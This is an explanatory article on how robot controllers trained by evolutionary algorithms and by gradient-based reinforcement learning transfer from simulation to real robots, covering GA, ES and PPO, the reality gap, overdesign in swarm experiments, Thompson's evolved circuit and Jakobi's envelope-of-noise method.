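# How evolved and gradient-trained controllers transfer from simulation to real robots and to new conditions

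## Two ways to train a controller, and what it means to transfer

A robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Engineers mostly train controllers in a simulator, where they can run a thousand virtual robots and falls cause no damage, and then load the trained controller onto a physical robot. The simulator never matches the physical robot exactly, so a robot that walks well in simulation may stumble in reality.

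The training methods come from two traditions. Evolutionary robotics, which took shape in the early 1990s with groups at EPFL in Switzerland and the University of Sussex, randomly varies whole controllers and keeps those that score well. Gradient-based reinforcement learning runs one controller, calculates how each of its internal numbers should change to earn more reward, and adjusts them a little at a time. It is hard to say which tradition produces controllers that transfer better, because the methods differ in several ways at once and "better" depends on what one measures.

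For example, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In simulation, the robot learned to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles while following speed and heading commands. Fifty times a second, the controller's neural network receives the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of the ground around the body. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a simple control loop at the motors converts the targets into torques. A trial lasts at most 20 simulated seconds and ends early if the body hits the ground. The score is a weighted sum of nine terms. It mainly rewards keeping to the commanded velocity, with deductions for collisions and rough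 movement. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty minutes for uneven ground.

The network is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means finding a list with high fitness, which is the total score over one or more trials.

### Three procedures

A genetic algorithm (GA) finds such a list by selection. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately bare version, mostly on Atari games, and it would work the same way on a walking robot:

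1. Create a population of random parameter lists (1,000 in their Atari runs), run a trial with each, and record its fitness.
2. Keep the best few as parents and discard the rest.
3. Pick a parent at random, copy it, and add a little Gaussian noise to every weight. Repeat until only one place in the new population is empty.
4. Fill that place with an unaltered copy of the best individual, and start again.

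A mediocre controller can score well in a single trial by luck, so they gave the top ten individuals 30 extra trials each before choosing the best. For simplicity, they left out recombining the weights of two parents, which many GAs do. The algorithm computes no gradients, but random mutation and selection were enough to train networks with more than four million weights.

An evolution strategy (ES) also mutates weights, but uses the results differently. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, developed at OpenAI, there is one parameter list, $\theta$, and no lasting population. Each round draws $n$ random perturbations $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, runs a trial with each perturbed copy $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, and records the fitness $F_i$. The noise scale $\sigma$ sets how far the copies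 stray. Then the list moves:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \, \epsilon_i$$

The step is the average of fitness times perturbation, divided by the noise scale and multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$. Salimans and colleagues drew perturbations in mirrored pairs, adding $\epsilon$ to the weights in one copy and subtracting it in the other. If the first copy has a fitness of 12 and the second has 8, the pair contributes $12\epsilon - 8\epsilon = 4\epsilon$ to the sum, which moves $\theta$ in the direction of $\epsilon$. If both score 10, the terms cancel and $\theta$ doesn't move. In practice, they replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one extreme trial could not dominate the step. The next round then draws new perturbed copies.

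*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used to train the ANYmal controller. In PPO, the randomness is in the actions. For a robot, the network typically outputs an average value for each action, and the robot takes an action drawn at random around that average. PPO runs the current controller for a while, checks which draws turned out well, and makes those more likely.

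To judge whether an action turned out well, training uses a second estimator, the value function or critic, which learns to predict how much reward is still to come from a given state. The advantage of an action is the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction for that state. Suppose the robot stands at the foot of a steep stair, where the critic predicts 5 more points, and a random draw lifts a front foot slightly higher than usual. If the robot then collects 7 points, the action has an advantage of +2. On flat ground, where the critic predicts 9, the same 7 points would give −2.

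Backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight affects a network's output, then gives the change in weights that makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less so. It runs only through the network, so the simulator can remain a black box. PPO makes several passes over the same batch of experience, which risks moving the controller far from the one that gathered the data. To limit this, PPO removes the incentive to push an action's probability outside a range around its old value, such as 0.8 to 1.2 times that value. On seven simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random controller gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, though one very low task score pulled the second average below zero.

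### Why ES sits between the families

By name and ancestry ES belongs with evolution. By what it computes, it arguably does not. Such and colleagues class it as a gradient-based method and reserve "gradient-free" for their GA, and the mathematics supports them. The ES step estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the fitness, namely the average fitness of the whole cloud of perturbed copies around $\theta$:

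$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma} \, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

The perturbations average to zero, so subtracting the unperturbed fitness $F(\theta)$ from every score doesn't change the expected result. The estimate then uses $\left(F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) - F(\theta)\right)/\sigma$, the change in score per unit of movement in a random direction. This is a slope, measured by trying perturbations instead of by calculus. The 2025 paper *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* still builds on Gaussian perturbations of this kind.

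Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, go further and call the OpenAI strategy and PPO the most similar methods of the two families. Both learn only from trials of the current controller or close copies of it, and both feed an estimated gradient to the Adam optimizer. Most other evolutionary algorithms neither estimate a gradient nor use Adam.

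| | GA | OpenAI's ES | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation enters | the weights | the weights | the actions |
| Unit that receives a score | a whole trial | a whole trial | each action, against the critic's prediction |
| Gradient | none | estimated from samples | computed by backpropagation from sampled actions |
| Carried into the next round | several parents | one parameter list | one parameter list and a critic |

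Salimans and colleagues show that, for the simplest policy gradient, the noise in the gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in a trial, because every action adds its own randomness, whereas the noise in the ES estimate does not depend on trial length. Critics and discounting (giving distant rewards less weight) reduce the noise for methods like PPO, but risk biasing the gradient. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that ES tends towards parameters that tolerate perturbation, because it optimizes the average score of the cloud.

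Comparing evolved with gradient-trained controllers therefore mixes several differences. If an ES controller transfers better than a PPO controller, the use of a gradient can't be the reason, because both methods use one. The reason might be where the noise is added, or that ES has no critic. A good result for ES is also weak evidence about GAs, which use mutations as ES does but don't use a gradient.

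### What changes when the robot leaves the simulator

The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the real world. People often use the same term for the drop in performance that these differences cause, but *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls that drop the performance gap. The distinction is useful because one gap can be large while the other is small. For example, if a simulator gets the floor's colour wrong, there is a reality gap, but a robot without a camera performs no worse because of it.

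At least five kinds of change can meet a controller at deployment, and only some of them are faults of the simulator:

- **Sensor and motor noise.** Real readings jitter, drift and arrive late, and real motors respond with a lag. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators often use plain Gaussian noise of fixed size, while real noise depends on motion, temperature and surfaces.
- **Different physics.** The floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the legs flex, or a sagging battery leaves the motors short of torque.
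- **Different appearance.** Lighting, textures and lens effects alter what a camera delivers although the task is the same.
- **A damaged or worn body.** Gears loosen gradually, or a leg breaks. The controller now drives a different robot.
- **A new layout or opponent.** The stairs have an unfamiliar shape, or in a game the other player behaves differently. The simulator may be perfectly accurate here and simply never have contained the case.

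*Physical AI* (2026) divides the sim-to-real gap along similar lines and adds a mismatch of objectives, where an outcome meets the simulator's criterion for success but would fail in reality. Its example is a part pushed to the right depth in a fixture that would not hold it. Each kind of gap needs its own remedy, so it matters which one an experiment tested. For example, a controller's tolerance of sensor noise is weak evidence that it can cope with a broken leg.

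An out-of-distribution test uses conditions outside the range met in training. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated ANYmal a floor friction between 0.5 and 1.25 (varying the simulator like this is called domain randomization). A real floor at 0.9 falls inside that range, whereas one at 0.2 would be out of distribution. When several quantities vary, a test can fall between these two cases by combining values that were each met in training, but never together. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this combinatorial interpolation. For example, training may have included slippery floors and heavy loads, but never a heavy load on a slippery floor.

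Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using six simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopper whose motor power, body density and joint friction they could change. PPO succeeded in 78 per cent of trials when training and testing used the same fixed settings, 71 per cent when both drew from the same moderate range, and 48 per cent when the test settings fell outside the training settings. A2C, a related gradient-based method, also started at 78 per cent but fell only to 77 and then 64, so the two methods ended about 15 points apart outside their training conditions. The last figure for each method combines three tests, two of which used controllers trained on a single fixed setting. Even a mild variation is out of distribution for such a controller, so whether a test is out of distribution always depends on the training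 settings too.

Zero-shot transfer means using the controller in the new setting with no further training or search there. Adaptation involves some learning or search in the new setting, as when a robot with a broken leg tries several gaits and keeps the best. Kirk and colleagues still count a network with memory as zero-shot if it adjusts its behaviour within a trial, provided nothing carries over to the next trial. They also rule out using data from the test setting. Under a strict reading of that rule, even ANYmal is a borderline case, because Rudin and colleagues trained the controller entirely in simulation but set the simulated sensor noise from measurements on the real robot. Most roboticists would probably still call it zero-shot.

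### Measuring transfer

Suppose controller A scores 100 in simulation and 60 on the real robot, while controller B scores 70 in simulation and 65 on the real robot. B is the better choice because it loses fewer points (5 against 40) and scores higher on the real robot.

Now suppose A falls only to 75 and B's scores stay the same. A still loses more than B, 25 points against 5, but it scores 10 points higher on the real robot. The two measures now give opposite rankings, so a paper could truthfully report that either controller "transfers better".

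This problem appears in published work. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) ranks a method higher if its controllers show a smaller absolute difference between simulated and real scores, provided the difference between methods is statistically significant. By that rule, B wins the second case. A controller that stands still and scores 10 both in simulation and on the real robot would also win, because its loss is zero. Because the rule uses the absolute difference, a controller that scored 70 in simulation and improved to 80 on the real robot would rank below B.

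Kirk and colleagues make the same complaint about random controllers, whose gap is also about zero. They still think the gap is useful to someone who cannot test before deployment, and who may prefer a controller whose simulated score reliably predicts how it will perform once deployed, even if another would probably do better. But they advise looking first at performance in the test setting and using the gap to break ties or where assurance matters most. That seems right for comparing training methods too, with simulator scores reported alongside so that readers can see whether the winner was already better in simulation.

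The choice of score also matters. Total reward reflects partial progress, but it can change for reasons unrelated to skill. Packer and colleagues note that a slightly heavier torso changes a walking robot's energy use, and therefore its reward, even though the goal is still to walk 20 metres. They counted successes for that reason. But a success rate doesn't distinguish a controller that fails one trial in ten by stopping from one that fails just as often by falling down the stairs.

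Aljalbout and colleagues also describe using the correlation between simulated and real scores as a measure for whole sets of controllers. A value near +1 means that the controllers rank in much the same order in simulation and in reality. In the first invented case, the order on the real robot is the reverse of the order in simulation. In the second, the order is the same, even though A's score still drops by 25 points. With only two controllers, the correlation can only be −1 or +1, so the measure needs a larger set to be informative. It assesses the simulator more than any one controller.

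## Why controllers that excel in simulation fail on real robots

A controller can earn a high score in simulation in two ways. It can do the task well, or it can do something that earns points only because the simulator is wrong. The training algorithm receives a single total that mixes the two. If $\theta$ is the list of weights, then

$$F_{\text{sim}}(\theta) = F_{\text{real}}(\theta) + e(\theta)$$

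where $e(\theta)$ is the number of points that this particular controller gains or loses through the simulator's errors. The same error helps some controllers far more than others. If the simulated floor has too little friction, for example, a gait that slides may gain a lot, while a gait that lifts its feet gains almost nothing.

Suppose a stepping gait moves a robot at 5 cm per second both in simulation and in reality, while a sliding gait reaches 7 cm per second in simulation but only 1 on a real floor. A genetic algorithm that compares the simulated scores keeps the sliding gait and discards the stepping one. PPO would probably also settle on the sliding gait, because it makes sliding movements more probable when they earn more reward than the critic predicts. A controller overfits the simulator when it relies, as the sliding gait does, on features of the simulator that the real world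 lacks.

A longer search tries more candidates, so it has more chances to find one with a large $e$. A more flexible controller also adds chances because it can produce more kinds of behaviour. Either can therefore raise the simulated score while the real one falls, which is why some researchers treat transferability as a separate goal that conflicts with fitness.

### What happens as evolution continues

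Sliding gaits of this kind appeared when van Diggelen (2025), in *Robots Need Some Education*, evolved walking controllers for six small robots built from 3D-printed blocks and motorized hinges. Each controller was a network of coupled oscillators, one per joint. For each robot, he ran evolution 31 times in simulation, with 60 controllers in each of 100 generations, and scored each controller on its average speed over 30 seconds. Every tenth generation, he took the best controller from each run, picked the median of these, and ran it three times on the physical robot.

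The gap between simulated and real speed tended to grow over the generations. All six fitted trend lines slope upwards, but the line explains more than half of the variation for only one body, and about 5 per cent or less for three. The gap can also grow without the robot getting worse, as it did for two robots whose real speed stayed much the same while their simulated speed rose.

The robot's body seems to have mattered more than the length of the evolutionary search. Two robots that could step on four legs had an average gap of about 1 cm per second between simulated and real speed, and the other four had gaps of about 2 cm per second. Some of those four relied on badly modelled floor contact from the start, so their controllers could exploit the error without many generations of evolution. Van Diggelen also found that the best controller for each body lost no more on the real robot than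 the median ones did, which is evidence against the idea that the highest simulated scores are always the most inflated.

*Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016) provides clearer evidence that extra search can do harm. The experiment used a swarm of 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 cm across that all run the same program and sense only their surroundings. The swarm had to gather on either of two black patches and was scored by the share of robots on the more crowded patch at the end.

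Birattari and colleagues studied EvoStick, a plain genetic algorithm for neural networks. It tests 100 networks ten times each, keeps the best 20, and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of those 20. They ran it 30 times for 256 generations, saved the best network at generations 4, 16, 64 and 256, and tested each saved network once in simulation and once on the robots. Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the robots, and both changes were statistically significant. They call this overdesign, by analogy with overfitting in machine learning, and suggest stopping the search early. The networks had only 50 weights, so overfitting doesn't require a large network. Birattari and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one method and one task.

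### Four evolutionary algorithms on a robot swarm

If EvoStick transfers badly, a better evolutionary algorithm might do the job. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods*, tested this with the same type of robot. They compared EvoStick with three more sophisticated algorithms:

- CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that describes its population statistically, including how the different weights vary together.
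- xNES is a close relative of CMA-ES that derives all its update rules from one principle.
- NEAT evolves the wiring of the network along with the weights.

Hasselmann and colleagues tested nine algorithm variants: CMA-ES and xNES, each with and without a hidden layer, NEAT in four configurations, and EvoStick. Each network had 25 inputs, covering nearby obstacles, light, floor colour and neighbouring robots, and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. Every variant used the same simulator and was allowed 200,000 simulation runs per design. For all of them, the researchers also took the usual precautions against the reality gap, adding noise to the simulation models and randomizing the starting conditions.

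The 20 robots had to carry out five missions in a walled arena of about 5 square metres:

| Mission | What the robots must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| XOR-aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | Robots on the more crowded area, added up over time |
| Homing | Gather on a black area across the arena | Robots there at the end |
| Foraging | Travel between food sources and a nest | Completed round trips |
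| Shelter | Gather in an area with walls on three sides | Robots inside, added up over time |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct passages minus wrong-way passages |

Each variant produced ten controllers per mission, 450 in all, which Hasselmann and colleagues tested in simulation and on the real swarm. For comparison, they included a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. It has no parameters to optimize, so it shows what a swarm can score without training.

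All nine variants clearly beat the random walk in simulation, but their performance dropped sharply on the real robots, where they did only marginally better than the random walk. The few differences between the variants in simulation also disappeared. The more sophisticated algorithms, CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT, had no relevant advantage over EvoStick in either setting.

The real robots tended to cluster, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think friction is the likely cause, because simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls, whereas real ones got stuck. The real robots also differed slightly from one another in their sensors and motors, while the simulated ones were identical. Some real robots therefore followed irregular paths, whereas the simulated swarm had circled in an orderly way. Crowding made both problems worse.

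The random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality, which Hasselmann and colleagues take as evidence that the simulator was reasonably faithful. This is only a partial check, because a random walk needs to detect obstacles and turn but does not use light, floor colour or the positions of neighbours. The simulator could model those inaccurately without affecting the random walk's score.

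The training budget may also have contributed to the collapse. If EvoStick used its usual 1,000 simulation runs per generation, 200,000 runs amount to about 200 generations. On a similar gathering task, Birattari and colleagues saw performance on real robots decline between generations 64 and 256. A shorter search might have transferred somewhat better, although nobody tested this for the other algorithms or missions here.

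### Chocolate and the space of possible controllers

The study also tested a method named Chocolate, which was trained in the same simulator with the same budget. It too lost performance on the real robots, but much less than the neural networks did, and it scored significantly higher on those robots than all nine variants.

Chocolate controls the robots by assembling prewritten modules into a probabilistic finite-state machine, rather than by using a neural network. The machine is always in one state and switches to another when some condition holds, sometimes with an element of chance. Its states are chosen from six behaviours: explore, stop, approach the light, avoid the light, approach neighbours and avoid neighbours. Six conditions can trigger a switch, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. A machine can have up to four states, each with up to four outgoing connections.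 For example, a swarm could gather on a black patch if each robot explores until it reaches black floor, stops, and then starts exploring again with a small probability at each step.

An optimizer chooses the modules, connects them and tunes their parameters. Chocolate's optimizer is Iterated F-race, an improved version of an algorithm called F-race. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, describe how F-race works:

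1. Draw a set of candidate controllers at random.
2. Test all the remaining candidates on a new starting situation.
3. Use a statistical test to find candidates that perform significantly worse than at least one other, and drop them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one candidate remains or the budget runs out.

The difference between Chocolate and EvoStick more likely comes from the set of controllers each method can produce than from how it searches for them. Both methods select controllers by trial, without gradients or backpropagation, so the difference can't be due to gradient-based training. It isn't evidence against evolution in general either, because sampling candidates and keeping the good ones worked well when the candidates were state machines.

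Chocolate's designers restricted that set on purpose. It belongs to a family of methods that Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *AutoMoDe*, based on the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. Suppose someone fits a model $\hat f$ to a random sample of data in order to estimate a true function $f$. Averaged over many possible samples, the squared error at a point $x$ splits into two parts:

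$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\left[\hat f(x)\right]$$

The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the fitted models over all samples. A straight line fitted to curved data has a high bias because it misses the curve whatever the sample. The second part is the variance, or how much the fitted model changes from sample to sample. A very flexible curve has a high variance because it fits the random variation in each sample. More flexibility usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the total error is often smallest at an intermediate level of flexibility.

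For a robot controller, the simulator is like the training sample and reality is like new data. A neural network can represent far more behaviours than a controller with four states built from ready-made modules, including many that work well only in the simulator. Restricting the controller this way may rule out the best possible one, but it also rules out many that would exploit the simulator's errors.

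The theorem applies here only by analogy, because it concerns random samples, whose chance errors average out as the sample grows. A simulator with the wrong friction has the same error in every run, so more runs won't correct it. Birattari and colleagues therefore present the link between a controller's complexity and its performance on real robots as a hypothesis.

Some evidence suggests that the restriction matters more than the optimizer. Vanilla, an earlier method, uses the same modules as Chocolate but optimizes with plain F-race. Francesca and colleagues compared it with EvoStick and with five human experts on five new swarm tasks, which the experts had defined without knowing which methods would compete. Each expert programmed one task freely and another using only Vanilla's modules. On the real robots, Vanilla did better than EvoStick, so the modules were enough even with a weaker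 optimizer than Chocolate's. The experts did better than Vanilla when they had to use the modules and worse when they could program freely. This suggests that the restriction helps human designers too, although there was only one expert per task and condition.

In a second round, Chocolate beat both Vanilla and the experts. Chocolate differs from Vanilla only in its stronger optimizer, so stronger search helped in this case. This fits the equation at the start of this section. If few of the available controllers gain much from the simulator's errors, a stronger search mostly finds controllers that are better at the task.

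However, the size of the space may not be the whole explanation, because the modules also contain the knowledge of people who knew the e-puck. Every behaviour except stopping includes obstacle avoidance, which should reduce the main problem in the evolved swarms, where robots got stuck against walls and each other. A restricted set of badly chosen modules might transfer no better than a network.

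Hasselmann and colleagues found no clear difference on the robots between the networks without a hidden layer, which had 50 weights, and the CMA-ES and xNES networks with one, which had about 350. This gives little support to the idea that smaller networks are better. But it is a weak test, because all the networks scored so close to the random walk that any difference between them would have been hard to detect.

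### A second simulator in place of reality

In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari tested a common explanation for the drop in performance, that reality is more complex than any simulator. They used no robots, but trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, which they call a pseudo-reality. If performance drops even though the second simulator is no more complex than the first, greater complexity isn't necessary for the drop to occur.

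The two simulators in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) used the same physics and differed only in their noise settings. Wheel noise was 0.05 in the training simulator and 0.15 in the test simulator. Light-sensor noise increased from 0.05 to 0.90, and the probability that a robot fails to locate a neighbour increased from 0.85 to 0.90. Noise in the obstacle and floor sensors was the same in both.

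These changes were enough to reproduce a reversal seen in earlier experiments, where EvoStick had beaten Vanilla in simulation but lost to it on the real robots. *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, a 2018 conference paper, calls such a reversal a rank inversion. Ligot and Birattari had chosen the test simulator by trial and error to reproduce it, so the first experiment shows only that an artificial gap can cause a rank inversion. In a second experiment, they drew many test simulators at random from a range of noise settings around the original and got the same overall result.

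One could still object that the test simulator was simply closer to reality and that training should have used it from the start. Ligot and Birattari checked this with real robots. They used EvoStick and Chocolate to design controllers in each simulator for foraging and aggregation, ten per combination, and ran all 80 on the swarm. This is the average share of the simulated score that each method lost:

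| | Trained in the original simulator | Trained in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |

Controllers trained in the second simulator scored no better on the robots than those trained in the first. The second simulator had been a useful test because the controllers had not trained in it. Once controllers were trained in it, its scores became unreliable too.

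The same paper applies the test to 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions. Ligot and Birattari measured prediction error as the square of $(\text{predicted score} - \text{real score})/\text{real score}$. For evolved neural networks, the median error in the training simulator was almost 26, equivalent to predicting about six times the real score. In the second simulator, it was 1, equivalent to predicting twice the real score. For controllers made from modules, the median error was about 0.1 in both simulators. Many of the evolved networks came from Hasselmann and colleagues' experiment, so these figures are only partly independent confirmation.

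Predicting which of two controllers will do better on the robots is harder. Across 43,520 pairs, the training simulator was right 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the second simulator was right 54 per cent of the time. When the two controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a state machine, the training simulator was right 51 per cent of the time and the second simulator 67 per cent. A second simulator can therefore help identify fragile types of controller, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar controllers to use.

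These experiments also tested only one kind of mismatch, noise, whereas Hasselmann and colleagues blamed friction and differences between individual robots. The noise in the training simulator was set to match the real hardware, as is usual. Nick Jakobi's method from the 1990s instead uses noise to hide the features of a simulator that a controller should not rely on.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

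Training on physical hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but a controller can still come to rely on the particular hardware it was trained on. Thompson (1996) showed this in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* by evolving a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

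A designer would normally give such a circuit a clock or an external timing component. Thompson allowed neither and limited evolution to 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods of about 0.1 and 1 milliseconds. A genetic algorithm evolved 50 wiring plans at a time, each 1,800 bits long. It loaded every plan onto the real chip and scored it on ten half-second tones in random order. The experiment took two to three weeks, and by about generation 4,100 the best circuit worked without visible faults.

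Thompson then fixed the cells' outputs at constant values to find which cells affected performance, and only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A standard digital simulation leaves out such effects, and human designers normally try to avoid them.

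The circuit worked perfectly from roughly 26 to 36°C, the range of temperatures that the chip had gone through during evolution. At 23.5°C and 43°C, its output was no longer steady. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the evolved population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

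These losses are small next to EvoStick's 81 per cent, and the population recovered quickly. They still show that the circuit had adapted to one patch of silicon at certain temperatures. Thompson expected that a different chip might cause more trouble, but had not tried one. He planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design would score well only if it worked on all of them.

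### The missing gradient-trained controllers

None of these experiments includes a controller trained by backpropagation, so they can't show whether evolution overfits more than gradient-based reinforcement learning does. The closest method tested is xNES, which, like OpenAI's evolution strategy, estimates a gradient from the scores of sampled controllers. It did no better on the robots than EvoStick, which uses selection alone. But besides using backpropagation, PPO differs from xNES by randomizing actions and evaluating each one with a critic. Either feature could affect how readily a controller comes to depend on the simulator's errors.

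The PPO-trained ANYmal controller has more than four times as many inputs as the swarm networks and still worked on a real robot, so a flexible neural network can transfer successfully. But Rudin and colleagues also varied the simulated friction during training, used a different simulator, and controlled a single robot instead of a swarm of 20. Any of these differences could explain why their controller transferred better.

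A fair test would be to train the same 25-input network with PPO, in the same simulator and with the same 200,000 runs, and load it onto the same e-pucks. It should also include other robots and simulators, since all the swarm experiments in this section come from one research group in Brussels. Some other swarm studies include reinforcement learning, but they change the environment in other ways.

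## Noise and random variation in evolutionary simulators

In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He argued that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they measure, and that a robot's movements are very hard to simulate.

Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey at the University of Sussex shared this worry but thought noise might help. They proposed building simulators from careful measurements of the robot, including its noise, and adding more noise than the robot has. A controller that works under this extra "envelope" of noise might also work despite the simulator's errors.

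### Three noise levels on a small robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the idea on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure light. The simulator traced ten rays from each sensor to find the distances to objects, then calculated the sensor's reading with a formula fitted to data from the real robot.

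The robot had two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, it had to drive fast and straight around a 50 cm square arena with four cylinders. In light seeking, it had to reach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. For each task, a genetic algorithm evolved small neural networks at three noise levels: none, the level observed on the real robot, and double that level. Jakobi and his co-authors ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, 30 times in all.

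They then loaded the controllers onto the real Khepera and gave each one two marks out of ten. One mark was for how well it behaved in simulation, and the other was for how closely its real behaviour corresponded to its simulated behaviour. These are the averages:

| | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, correspondence | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking, correspondence | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
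| Obstacle avoidance, quality in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Light seeking, quality in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Controllers evolved with the observed level of noise had the best average in every row. On the real robot, controllers generally moved more erratically if they had evolved with less noise than the real world, and less erratically if they had evolved with more.

The marks are weak evidence, however, because the authors awarded them subjectively, each average covers only five controllers, and the individual marks overlap. In light seeking, one controller with a correspondence mark of 2 lowers the double-noise average, and the other four average 6.25. A controller can also have high correspondence without performing well. One light seeker got 10 for correspondence but only 5 for quality, because its behaviour was equally mediocre in simulation and on the real robot.

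One obstacle avoider, evolved without noise, always turned exactly 90 degrees in simulation, which let it circle the room indefinitely and score well. The real Khepera never turns by exactly the same angle twice, so it could not keep to that circuit. The controller also ignored the sensors on one side, and the robot hit objects.

The light seeker with the mark of 2 had the opposite problem, because it depended on the excess noise. It used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were lit too weakly for the network to respond. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. This rarely happened on the real Khepera, which jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the wall.

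A controller can therefore overfit to noise, as it can to other features of the simulator. The light seeker had adapted to noise, but this did not make it robust.

The kind of noise may matter as well as the amount. Simulators usually draw the noise for each sensor independently, but *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (Meeden, 1998) found that real light sensors often fluctuate together. Two sensors an inch apart were 85 per cent correlated when a bulb was two feet away, but only 5 per cent correlated when it was one foot away. Meeden then evolved Khepera controllers in two simulators, ten times in each. One simulator had 5 per cent independent noise, and the other had 3 per cent noise shared by all the sensors and 2 per cent independent noise.

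Both sets of controllers lost much of their fitness on the real robot. The set evolved with shared noise lost less, but the difference was not statistically significant. After further evolution on the robot, the difference was significant but small (0.795 against 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1). At a total noise level of 10 per cent, the two sets performed similarly.

### Modelling only what the controller needs

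These simulators were meant to copy the robot, which gets harder as robots become more complex. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff argued in 1996 that accurate simulators would eventually run too slowly to be worth using, or take more time to build than they saved. Evolving controllers on physical robots was also slow. In one experiment, collision-free driving took 65 hours to evolve on a Khepera.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a way to use crude simulators. The designer models a few things roughly and varies everything at random from trial to trial. Jakobi hypothesized that if a controller still scores well in every trial, it will work on the real robot, and "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulator is.

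Jakobi also changed the definition of success. In the 1995 experiments, success meant that a controller behaved the same way in simulation and in reality. Jakobi later counted a controller as successful if it reliably did its task on the real robot, regardless of how it had behaved in simulation.

The method divides a simulator into two parts. The base set consists of the interactions between robot and environment that the designer has chosen to model, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. These interactions must be enough for the task. The implementation aspects are the other features the simulator needs to run, which have no basis in reality.

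Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points at a wall. That range belongs to the base set. The simulator still has to return a particular number each time, and it might always return 7. The rule for choosing the number is an implementation aspect. A controller that relies on always reading 7 would probably fail on the real robot.

According to Jakobi, a controller will transfer if it meets two conditions:

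- **It is base set exclusive.** It relies only on the interactions in the base set and ignores the implementation aspects.
- **It is base set robust.** It still works when the real interactions differ somewhat from the simulated ones.

Random variation is supposed to enforce both conditions. The designer varies the implementation aspects so much that no controller can reliably exploit them. The base set needs smaller variations, roughly as large as the simulator's likely errors. Fitness is the average over several trials, so evolution favours controllers that do well across all the variations.

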